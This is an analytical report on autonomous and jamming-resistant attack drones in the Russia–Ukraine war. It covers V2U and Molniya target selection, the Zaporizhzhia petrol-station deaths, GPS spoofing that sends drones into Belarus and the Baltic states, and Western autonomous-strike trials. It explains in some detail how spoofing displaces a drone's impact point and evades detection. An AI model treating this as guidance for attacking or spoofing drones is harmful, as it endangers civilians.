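A Lancet operator has described a more limited aid called "Ira", which he can switch on in the last phase of an attack and which "takes over and does the job". By his account, he finds the target and decides when to hand over control, so Ira is a form of target lock. CSIS thinks it is the same software as IRRA, which ZALA sells to civilian customers for spotting fires and damaged energy equipment in live video. The similar names suggest a link, but they don't prove that the military version has all the same functions.

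People also search for the target before a Lancet attack. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where people select the target and send coordinates and images to the Lancet. If jamming then cut the link, the Lancet would presumably still have the coordinates, or a lock if the operator had already made one. The lock can fail, as in the 2024 footage of a Lancet veering into debris. CSIS's assessment relies on footage and interviews. Examining the computer from a recovered Lancet could show what the weapon can recognise, but not who chose the target in a particular attack.

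### The V2U

The V2U is a newer loitering munition whose developer is unknown. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's main conclusion, that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

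The recovered parts are better evidence of how the V2U navigates than of how it picks targets. It carries a good camera, a large amount of image storage and a downward-facing laser sensor. Ukrainian intelligence suggested that it finds its position by comparing the camera picture with stored images. These early examples also had a satellite-navigation receiver and a connection to a Ukrainian mobile phone network, through which an operator could fly them by video.

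In Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Sam Cranny-Evans accepts that the onboard computer could also run recognition software. How well it would find targets depends on its training. Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise, because little else looks like them. But both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles near the front, and a drone would struggle to identify those as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. Cranny-Evans found the navigation more interesting than the targeting, since it was unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

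A weapon can navigate by camera without choosing its target. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were matching camera images to stored ones in the 1980s. The missiles used this method to reach targets that people had chosen.

According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The missing modem strongly supports part of that conclusion, because no operator could have taken part after launch, but it does not show that the software selected targets.

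CSIS bases this on reports that the V2U runs a trained object-detection network, and on the drone's behaviour in combat. CSIS's account of the software is hard to follow. Such networks normally assign each object to a class, such as "truck" or "person", but CSIS writes that the V2U recognises vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them. A weapon that only reacted to contrast and motion could not tell an army truck from a delivery van.

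### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The main reported case of the V2U choosing its own targets comes from Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. On 24 May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who has inspected recovered V2Us, described an attack there by seven of the drones. He said they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle overhead and then dived.

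In CSIS's retelling, a group of drones left its planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, which CSIS treats as evidence that the drones selected their target autonomously. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have seen the market on video and chosen it. Neither CSIS nor the earlier accounts explain how anyone knew what the planned mission was, which is also needed to establish that the drones left it.

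John Hardie's Long War Journal analysis was more cautious. If the targets were civilian and the drones did identify them, he saw two possible explanations. The software may have been unable to tell civilian objects from military ones, or its developers may have told it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often use them. Better recognition would help only in the first case. In the second, it would lead the drones to attack more civilian vehicles.

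Beskrestnov also thought the drones recognised one another by colours on their wings. CSIS considers this plausible but unconfirmed, while Hardie presumed that they communicated by mobile network or Wi-Fi. If the drones need only the colours to stay in a group, jamming could not break it up.

### The Molniya without an antenna

The Molniya is a one-way attack drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the Russian government later paid for mass production. It initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches and 400 Lancet launches in September 2025.

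An operator normally flies the Molniya by radio. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Beskrestnov had seen target lock at work in intercepted footage. CSIS describes a simple lock that follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not recognise what the object is. At this stage, onboard guidance was a fallback, as it was on the Ukrainian drones with target lock.

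Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, was the first to report a Molniya without a control link. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reprints an account of his Facebook post, dated 1 July 2026. He wrote that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian facility. He had seen the same arrangement on the V2U and called its appearance on the Molniya a bad sign. He thought navigation, target search and attack were all moving towards full autonomy.

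That was a finding about the drone's parts and a forecast of what they would do, but within days the claims became firmer. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that on 3 July Beskrestnov called the aircraft an "AI-enabled autonomous version" and said that Russia was using it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. On 9 July, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) stated as fact that the drone handled navigation, target search and the final attack by itself. Beskrestnov may have learned more between his two posts, but neither article describes any new evidence of target search.

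### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Much better evidence came from an attack on 6 July, when a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

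They told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence for autonomy. The drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The memory was unencrypted, and officials said it held images of the terrain along the route and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

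This evidence goes well beyond that from Libya, where investigators published nothing about the Kargu-2's software settings, but it still depends on Ukrainian officials for the most important point, the code. Kramer's colleagues saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the photographs could not show what the software was for. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

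Retellings have also exaggerated the software's role. The introduction to an interview in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) says the drone chose its target independently, but omits that people had sent it to the petrol station. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool", while Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were deciding to strike. Both descriptions are partly right, because the software apparently picked an object, but only from the few at a place people had already decided to attack.

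The deaths are therefore poor evidence that software mistook civilians for soldiers. The drone hit a wall because it failed to steer around a building. If it had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment offices. The people who chose petrol stations as targets endangered civilians however well the software worked.

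Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. But CSIS's study mentions earlier civilian casualties from the V2U. Both can be true if those casualties were injuries, or if nobody had established who or what chose the targets.

### What wreckage shows about selection

Without an antenna, the drone could not have received radio commands from an operator. It could still have flown to fixed coordinates, matched what it saw to a stored picture of one building, or searched an area for any object of a certain type. A camera and a computer are useful for all three.

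| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, modem or control cable | Nobody could steer the drone or call off the attack after launch | How it found its target |
| No radio transmissions in flight | No operator was receiving video by radio | How it found its target |
| Stored images of terrain | It could navigate by camera | Whether it was heading for one fixed place |
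| Code for recognising types of object | It could select an object by itself | Whether it did so in this attack, and over how large an area |
| A hit on an object of the right type | Software may have selected it | Whether people had entered its position beforehand |

The last row is a particular problem with petrol stations, because anyone can find their positions on a map. Repeated hits on them would look much the same whether the drones recognised propane tanks or flew to stored coordinates. Hits on vehicles that had moved after the drone's launch would be better evidence of target recognition, since a drone flying to stored coordinates would miss them. An investigator would still have to rule out an operator, and nobody publicly did so at Velykyi Burluk.

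As with the Kargu-2, the best evidence would be the instructions people gave the drone, including any area they told it to search. Ukrainian officials appear to have read something like these instructions from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but they have not published what they found.

Later reports also leave the size of the search area unclear. In September 2026, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ*, a Russian news report, quoted Beskrestnov as saying that Molniyas carry the parameters of the buildings and equipment Russia wants to hit. A drone given the parameters of a particular building may only be finding a target that a person chose, while one given a type of equipment may be looking for a target of opportunity. In November, AIN stated as fact that Russian drones and missiles could lock onto targets and continue after losing contact, but it cited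 Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some could search for and choose targets themselves.

RT's *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov has also said Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. RT, a Russian state outlet, presented his remarks as Ukraine admitting that it had fallen behind. The article is weak support for his claim, since it repeats him and RT has its own reason to praise Russian weapons. If he is right, the method is crude, because a police officer may carry a rifle and a soldier trying to surrender may still have one on his back.

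### When there is no link to jam

Most of the weapons in earlier cases switched to onboard guidance when the link failed, so jamming affected whether a person or software finished the attack. On a V2U without a modem or a Molniya without an antenna, the onboard computer controls the drone from launch. There is no link to jam, and jamming satellite navigation has little effect if the drone can navigate by camera, so Ukraine has to shoot such drones down or hope that they miss.

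Defenders also lose warning of these drones, because many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals. Beskrestnov cautioned on 3 July that a detector "no longer saves you". This affects anyone in the city who relies on one, even if the drone is poor at recognising targets.

Russia also gives up the ability to call the drone back, move it to a better target or see what it hit. Beskrestnov suspected in May 2025 that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day to train their software, but Cranny-Evans pointed out that this works only if the drones or their data come back. A drone that has no link and explodes on impact sends back no data, so its makers would have to learn from other aircraft watching the attack. In exchange, Russia does not have to expose pilots, whom both armies now hunt. The Nvidia computer is also cheap. It sells for a few hundred dollars, about as much as an early Molniya,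 and the two together would still cost a small fraction of a Lancet.

The Harpy also attacks without an operator, but it homes in on radar signals, while the new drones recognize targets by their shape. The shape of a van or a fuel tank is a much weaker basis than a radar signal for judging whether an attack is justified.

Some experts told Kramer that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons because a drone, unlike an artillery shell, can assess what is in front of it. That would protect civilians only if the software checked for reasons not to strike. The code that Ukrainian officials described was for finding targets. A program could also check for people nearby and break off the attack, but none of the accounts of the V2U or the Molniya mentions such a check.

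It is not clear how common these weapons are. Beskrestnov wrote of mass use in July, but Kramer still called the system experimental in August, and Ukrainian officials dated the tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Many Molniyas still have a control link. Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using long-range Gerbera drones to control other Molniyas in flight, in the same month that he reported the version without an antenna. Jamming can still interrupt the commands sent through the Gerberas.

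## Drones that jamming sends off course and across borders

A drone that steers by camera, like the later V2Us, is hard to mislead by radio, but many of the long-range drones that Russia and Ukraine launch at each other still depend on satellite navigation. When an enemy blocks or falsifies the satellite signal, these drones can come down in a country that is not fighting in the war, though nobody programmed them to go there.

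### How a false position moves a drone

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can drift further off course the longer it flies. Russia's Baltic ports are roughly 800 kilometres from northern Ukraine. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a drone 14 kilometres off course, enough to cross a border if the route runs close to one.

Spoofing can move it much further. Let *x* be the drone's true position and *e* the error that the false signal adds, so that the computer places the drone at *x + e*. The drone dives when this computed position matches the target's coordinates, *T*. It therefore comes down at

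*x = T − e*

If a false signal places the drone 30 kilometres east of its true position, it hits the ground 30 kilometres west of the target. If its computed position never matches the target's, the drone may fly on until its fuel runs out.

*Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) quotes the analyst John Hardie on why spoofers work gradually. Russia fits its Shahed drones with the Kometa-M, a satellite receiver built to resist jamming. Hardie says the receiver can detect attempted jamming, but that spoofing is subtler. Software can easily reject a position that jumps 100 kilometres in a second, but a position that slides sideways at 5 metres per second looks much like the normal drift of inertial sensors. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would correct for that slide by turning about 6 degrees off its true course, and after an hour it would be 18 kilometres from its route.

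Spoofing undermines any fallback that depends on position. Suppose planners tell a drone to destroy itself if it comes within 20 kilometres of the Estonian border, and spoofing shifts its calculated position 25 kilometres too far east. The drone can then be 5 kilometres inside Estonia while its computer places it outside that limit. If the error is in the other direction, the drone destroys itself over permitted ground, perhaps over a town it was meant to pass. A no-strike boundary fails in the same two ways.

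If a drone's software detects that its position estimate is unreliable, it can use a timer instead. The timer limits how far the drone flies, but when it runs out, the drone comes down on whatever is below.

### Shaheds over Belarus

In July 2024, Russia's Geran-2 drones, its version of the Shahed-136, began regularly entering Belarus, a Russian ally. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, gave Vakulina monthly counts that rose from 9 in July to 49 in October and 151 in November. Espreso's *390 Russian Shaheds enter Belarus in 2024* reports the group's total for the year as 395, including five reconnaissance drones. Of these, 196 flew on to Ukraine or Russia, 189 disappeared, and 10 crashed or were shot down by air defences in Belarus and Latvia. One falling drone damaged a building.

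Ukrainian spoofing is the usual explanation, and Ukraine's air force has claimed to divert drones this way. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sends Shahed drones back to Russia and Belarus using spoofing technology*, the air force said it shot down 76 of the 188 drones Russia launched on 26 November 2024 and diverted 95 by spoofing. Only 43 drones entered Belarus between 24 and 26 November, so at least 52 of the 95 must have ended up elsewhere. The air force's "lost" category covers any drone that nobody shot down and that did not reach its target, so it would also include a decoy that ran out of fuel.

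Russia may have routed some drones through Belarus on purpose, which would also explain why about half of them flew out again. Belarus's response is evidence against this being the main explanation. It scrambled aircraft when 38 drones arrived on 24 and 25 November, which the Institute for the Study of War took as a sign that Belarus was unprepared (assessment carried in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare to redirect Shahed drones*). On 28 January 2025, Belarusian air defences shot down a drone over the Mozyr district (NV, *Belarusian air defense downs Russian Shahed drone*, 2025).

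Drones may have done more damage in Belarus than has been recorded. After a surveillance camera filmed a drone crashing in the town of Kalinkavichy in October 2024, the authorities detained the owner of the house with the camera. Hajun believes other crashes went unreported.

### The Shahed that fell in Latvia

On 7 September 2024 a Shahed crossed Belarus into Latvia, which has no border with Ukraine, and crashed in Gaigalava parish. It had flown about 100 kilometres past the border, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *An Armed Russian Drone Shakes Latvia's Defense System* (2024). Its 90 kilograms of explosives did not go off in the crash, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia*. The warhead was buried half a metre deep. In The Moscow Times' *Latvia Says Crashed Russian Drone Was Fully Armed Shahed* (2024), the commander of Latvia's armed forces says his forces neutralised it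 on the spot without a detonation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute instead describes a detonation, presumably controlled, that people felt three kilometres away. Nobody was hurt.

The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The Russian out of control drone that crashed in Gaigalava parish* (2024) says the drone lost control "presumably as a result of Ukrainian counteraction". This is a reasonable guess, since Shaheds were entering Belarus every month by then. Russia denied responsibility. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought a deliberate test of Latvia's defences was unlikely but did not rule it out. A drone that had merely drifted would probably not have crossed all of Belarus, so spoofing or a guidance failure explains the flight better than jamming alone.

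### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

Most of the strays reported in 2026 were Ukrainian drones from the campaign against Russian oil ports on the Baltic, close to Estonia and Finland. In an early case, during an attack on the port of Ust-Luga on 24 August 2025, a drone exploded in an Estonian field and left a crater. Vialko, in *Ukrainian drone goes off course and crashes in Estonian field*, reports that Estonian officials suspected Russian GPS interference.

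On 29 March 2026 two drones crashed near Kouvola in southern Finland. Nobody was hurt. Finnish police found an unexploded warhead on one of them (Inayatullah, 2026, *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*). Ukraine apologised and said the most likely cause was Russian electronic interference (Kauranen, 2026, *Stray Ukrainian drone that fell in Finland had a warhead, police say*). Investigators later found only a few kilograms of explosive, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones*. Ukraine flies these cheap decoys to make Russia waste expensive missiles.

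The incident with the most serious political consequences happened at Rēzekne in Latvia, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Early on 7 May, three drones entered Latvia from Russia. Two came down there and the third flew out again. C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) reports that the strike damaged four empty oil tanks and injured nobody. The damage could have been far worse if the tanks had been full. Residents heard explosions, so at least one warhead probably went off.

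Latvian officials first said they had held fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people on the ground. Potapkin (2026) recounts in *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* that the commander of the armed forces later admitted that sensors had missed the first drone. In Rēzekne, the alert reportedly arrived when people could already see and hear the drones. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) reports that the crisis ended with the collapse of the government. The drones set off the collapse but were not its only cause. Potapkin writes that the coalition was already divided over a loan to the national airline, and 43 members of parliament had voted to remove Sprūds in April.

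Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Latvian defense minister resigns after drone incursions*. C4ISRNET called his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But the statement came from the country that launched the drones, and where a drone comes down is weak evidence of intent. A transmitter protecting a port sends the same false signal to every receiver in range, and where each drone lands also depends on its route and when it receives the signal.

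Estonia has been more cautious. RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone* quotes a defence ministry official who said in the spring that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted". In December the defence minister, Martin Herem, still listed route-setting mistakes and technical faults as possible causes, along with jamming and damage from Russian air defences. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives his count of 39 entries on 12 days and six fallen drones. One of the six hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March. The plant is two kilometres from Russia, so a small error would have been enough to take the drone across the border.

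Herem accepted Ukraine's assurance that it did not plan routes through Estonia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones at nearby targets, so the 39 entries were less than 2% of the total. Even a low rate produces many incidents when attacks continue. On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, and one of the shelter warnings covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One drone reached Estonia after flying over Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for its route. Estonia and Latvia sounded further alerts on 27 November (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

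### What Russia has changed on the Geran

Russia has been making its Gerans harder to send off course. In October 2026 Beskrestnov warned that some now navigate by camera (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). These drones will probably stray into Belarus or Latvia less often and reach Ukrainian cities more often.

Russia has also given some Gerans a link to an operator. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes newer ones with mesh radios, which pass a signal from one aircraft to the next until it reaches an operator far beyond a single radio's range. Russia turned to these radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February. On 29 September Russia released video of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov concluded that a jet-powered Geran-5 had hit the building while a second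 drone circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming.

An operator can use such a link to steer a straying drone back on course, but also to hit a civilian building more accurately, as in Kyiv. If Ukraine shoots down a relay and breaks the link, the drone presumably still has its coordinates and can keep flying to them, as an older Geran would.

### Where the danger goes when a drone is lost

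A lost drone can land intact, explode in the air or keep flying. Each outcome endangers different people, and a drone without an accurate position cannot reliably select the least dangerous one.

A stray drone that lands without exploding endangers whoever finds it and the bomb-disposal team. In Iitti, Finland, a warhead broke off its drone and lay about a kilometre from the nearest settlement until the authorities detonated it, according to Ukrinform's *Unexploded drone munition safely disposed of in Finland*. *Stray drone*, the Estonian government's advice on kriis.ee, tells people who find a drone to treat it as an explosive device, keep others away and not post its location online, since that would draw a crowd. Investigators or an enemy can also recover the electronics from an intact drone, which is one reason an army might want it to destroy itself.

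A drone that destroys itself in flight no longer endangers whoever might have found it, but it does endanger people underneath. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, suggested in May that Ukraine build in "kill switches" that destroy a drone when it leaves its course. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026) quotes him as saying that this could happen "remotely and automatically". However, jamming may have cut the link needed to trigger the switch remotely, and spoofing may have falsified the position that an automatic switch relies on. A switch that compared several kinds of navigation would be harder to spoof. Treaties already require some weapons to become harmless, such as torpedoes that miss, but a torpedo can sink, while a disabled drone can still do damage where it falls.

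Even a switch that works does not control exactly where the pieces fall. Wreckage from a drone that breaks up at 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres per second takes about 14 seconds to reach the ground and, ignoring air resistance, lands some 700 metres further on. A drone that explodes over a field can drop its engine on a nearby village. Shooting a drone down carries the same risk, and an interviewee in the Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* warns that doing so over a city can be more dangerous than letting the drone fall in a field.

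If a stray drone is not shot down, it remains a danger to people further along its route. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* describes how Polish commanders did not fire at a Russian drone because they were concerned for civilians, and it flew back into Ukraine. The decision protected people in Poland but exposed Ukrainians to an armed drone again. Waiting until a drone is over open country can also fail. NATO jets made two unsuccessful attempts to shoot down a drone over Lithuania in November, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

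Exploding is probably the safest outcome for a drone over the sea or a large forest, but over a town it may be safer to fly on for another minute. A planner can write both rules, but the drone can apply them only if it can identify what is below. A camera that recognises buildings could help even when satellite navigation has failed.

### Who answers for the damage

The launching state chooses the warhead, the route and the fallback. Ukraine has partly accepted this responsibility. It apologised after the incidents in Kouvola and Rēzekne, and offered to send experts to help protect Baltic airspace. Pevkur thought it would be easier for Ukraine to control its own drones better. Ukraine could route them further from the border, although those routes might be longer or better defended.

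The jamming state can be blamed on the grounds that the drone would probably have stayed on its route without the interference. Latvia sent its protest note after Rēzekne to Russia, but on the broader grounds that Russia's war had created the danger and that the drones had come from Russian territory. Latvia could argue this without proving that anyone had jammed them. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, observes that Baltic governments generally stress Russia's responsibility as the aggressor more than that of Ukraine, which is defending itself. Potapkin thinks the Latvian government lost trust through this caution, because it waited nearly three days for a clear acknowledgement that the drones were Ukrainian.

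If whoever interferes with a drone is responsible for where it falls, then Ukraine too shares responsibility for the Shahed that fell in Gaigalava. Holding Russia responsible for everything that follows from its invasion avoids that conclusion, but then the jamming adds little to the case against Russia. It is better to distinguish blocking a signal to protect a city, which accepts a risk to other countries, from steering a drone towards a neighbour, which deliberately endangers it. Sybiha accuses Russia of such steering. Hardie's account of gradual spoofing suggests that Ukraine may have turned the drones that reached Belarus away from their targets without choosing where they went.

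The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set no general requirement of intent. According to the commission's commentary, when separate wrongful acts by several states contribute to the same damage, each state is responsible for its own conduct. A state can plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control, but not if it has assumed the risk of that event. Ukraine could have made this plea more easily in August 2025 than after dozens of similar incidents. Russia could argue that it was defending its ports, but that argument would be weak if it had deliberately steered drones into Latvia.

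Proving any of this could take years, and owners of damaged property need money sooner. In June 2026 Latvia's parliament voted to compensate losses from military incidents, 15min's *Latvijos parlamentas priėmė pataisas dėl kompensacijų už karinių incidentų nulemtus nuostolius* reports. The rules took effect on 10 July and cover direct losses from drones and other military incidents in peacetime, according to nra.lv's *Stājas spēkā unikālā kārtība par kompensācijām pēc militāra incidenta* (2026). A business that only had to close during an alert would probably get nothing, because its loss would be indirect.

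## Weapons given secondary targets or a search area before launch

A weapon designed to divert goes to an alternative that people chose before launch. They can list specific secondary targets, or draw an area and let the weapon attack any object of a permitted type inside it. By contrast, as far as anyone has shown, nobody chose where stray drones came down in Latvia and Finland.

### A list of targets or an area to search

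A list of targets set before launch might contain a particular radar site and, as the alternative, a particular ammunition depot. Someone will have looked at both, and the software determines only when to abandon the first, under conditions that people have also set. Such a list works as a fallback against jamming only if the weapon can change targets without a command. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can store 15 alternative targets, but it switches to one when someone sends a command by satellite, so jamming that link would block the switch.

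When people give a loitering munition a search area, as they do with the Harpy, they approve only a description of the target, such as "missile launcher". Any matching object the weapon attacks is a target of opportunity.

The difference between a target list and a search area is less sharp in practice. If a listed truck drives off, the weapon has to search around the stored position, so a list of vehicles becomes a set of small search areas. A very small search area, such as the petrol station to which people sent the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, is almost a list entry. US policy has a category in between, the "specific target group", which an operator can select as a whole.

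Ukraine currently prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. A drone that flies on to a depot listed before launch would seem to comply, because a person chose the depot, but one that searches an area for trucks and attacks the first match would not.

In January 2026 the American company Auterion tested something close to a target list at a military range in Florida. Auterion (2026) reports that one operator commanded three drones with live warheads, which destroyed three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the drones then found their own way, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Each drone had its own target, but if planners let one drone take over the target of another that had crashed, the three targets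 would become a list of alternatives. Janes describes a British demonstration that also aimed to let one person supervise several systems. The more weapons each operator has, the more decisions people need to make before launch, even if nobody jams the link.

The accounts of combat in Libya, Ukraine and Russia discussed so far contain no confirmed case of a weapon switching to a secondary target because of jamming. The closest is the V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk, in which the drones reportedly left their planned mission because of what they had detected rather than jamming. Such a switch could easily go unnoticed, because a depot that has been hit looks the same whether it was the weapon's first target or its second.

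### The Swedish trial

In September 2026 the technology press reported that a Swedish drone had picked out and bombed a vehicle in a trial without an operator's help. Amir (2026) notes in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map". The flight took place in January at Karlskoga, during an event that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held with about 20 start-ups and technology companies. Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University, supplied the targeting software.

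"NATO-backed" refers to Scaleout's place in DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new defence technology. SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, says Scaleout was selected in 2025. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) attributes the selection to the company's work on AI and cyber security. NATO's support for the company does not mean that NATO ran or approved this strike.

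According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the TechRadar story, people defined the mission and set its parameters beforehand, then pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by but never had to step in. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge of unspecified type and weight. It therefore did not have to destroy itself, as a loitering munition does. However, the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector reports that ALMA, the name attached to the drone, stands for Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition, a concept that Bofors presented in January and is still developing with start-ups.

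In its own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company Scaleout explains that people can set the criteria for ranking targets before each mission. The software updates the ranking during the flight, and the drone can turn to a higher-ranked object that comes into view. To an observer, this could look like a switch to a secondary target, although nobody chose the second object individually. Scaleout mentions no minimum score for an attack, so it is unclear whether a drone that found only poor candidates would attack the best of them or none.

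An armoured engineering vehicle is not among the three types of target Scaleout lists: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The organisers may have used one to stand in for a listed type, the software may have mislabelled it, or the two accounts may describe different flights. Scaleout also names the aircraft as an Airolit S1. However, Scaleout's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, links an "ALMA Demo" to the Bofors event, so the accounts probably concern the same trial.

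The accounts also conflict on whether anyone cut the link. Downing's (2026) *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* has "zero external comms" in its headline, and Scaleout's article opens with a drone that has no network connection, but InternetUA reports a connection throughout the exercise. Both versions could be right if the link stayed up for the standby pilot but the targeting software did not use it. In that case, the trial showed that the software could finish an attack without help, but not how the drone behaves at the moment a link fails. Scaleout does not report any jamming by the organisers. It also lists GPS drift among the errors its software had to cope with, so the drone seems to have had satellite navigation, which an enemy would probably jam as well.

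Neither Scaleout nor InternetUA gives the number of runs, the size of the area or a count of wrong choices. The number of runs matters a great deal because a drone that picks the right vehicle only half the time has an even chance of passing a single run and a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row. Scaleout admits that heavy fog challenged its recognition models and expects camouflage and unfamiliar targets to make them less accurate. According to InternetUA, Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the event.

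### What the makers of Jackal and Hivemind claim

Jackal, a small jet-powered missile from the American company Northrop Grumman, can also search for its target. Army Recognition's *U.S. Reveals Jackal Missile as an Autonomous Strike Weapon* describes it as built for combat where signals are jammed. The article relies on the company's publicity and on reporting tied to it. Jackal reportedly flies at about 600 kilometres per hour, has a range of more than 100 kilometres and can search for about 15 minutes. Northrop Grumman advertises automatic target recognition and navigation without GPS.

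Jackal's speed gives a moving target less time to get away. It would cover 100 kilometres in 10 minutes, while a propeller-driven weapon flying at 30 metres per second would take 56 minutes, so Jackal would have to search only about a thirtieth of the area to find a moving vehicle.

Army Recognition gives no test results for Jackal. It does not say whether a person has to approve the target, what the missile does when its link fails, or what happens if 15 minutes pass without a match. Social media posts describe several Jackals dividing targets among themselves by priority, but Army Recognition found no official confirmation that Northrop Grumman had demonstrated this.

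Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using the company's Hivemind autonomy software hit their targets at least 75% of the time "in real conflicts". The article's summary does not name the munitions or the conflicts. It also does not give the number of launches, the share that faced jamming, or the hit rate of the same munitions without Hivemind.

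The reliability of a hit rate depends on the number of launches. Nine hits in 12 launches is a rate of 75%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. With 75 hits in 100 launches, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. A hit rate can also hide the error that matters most for a weapon that searches, which is hitting the wrong target, because a drone that strikes a civilian truck may count as a hit.

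Shield AI has also tested Hivemind with the European drone maker Destinus. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* reports that the trial, in Segovia, included mid-flight changes of target. Those changes probably arrived over a link, in which case jamming could have blocked them.

### The same lost link with a list and with an area

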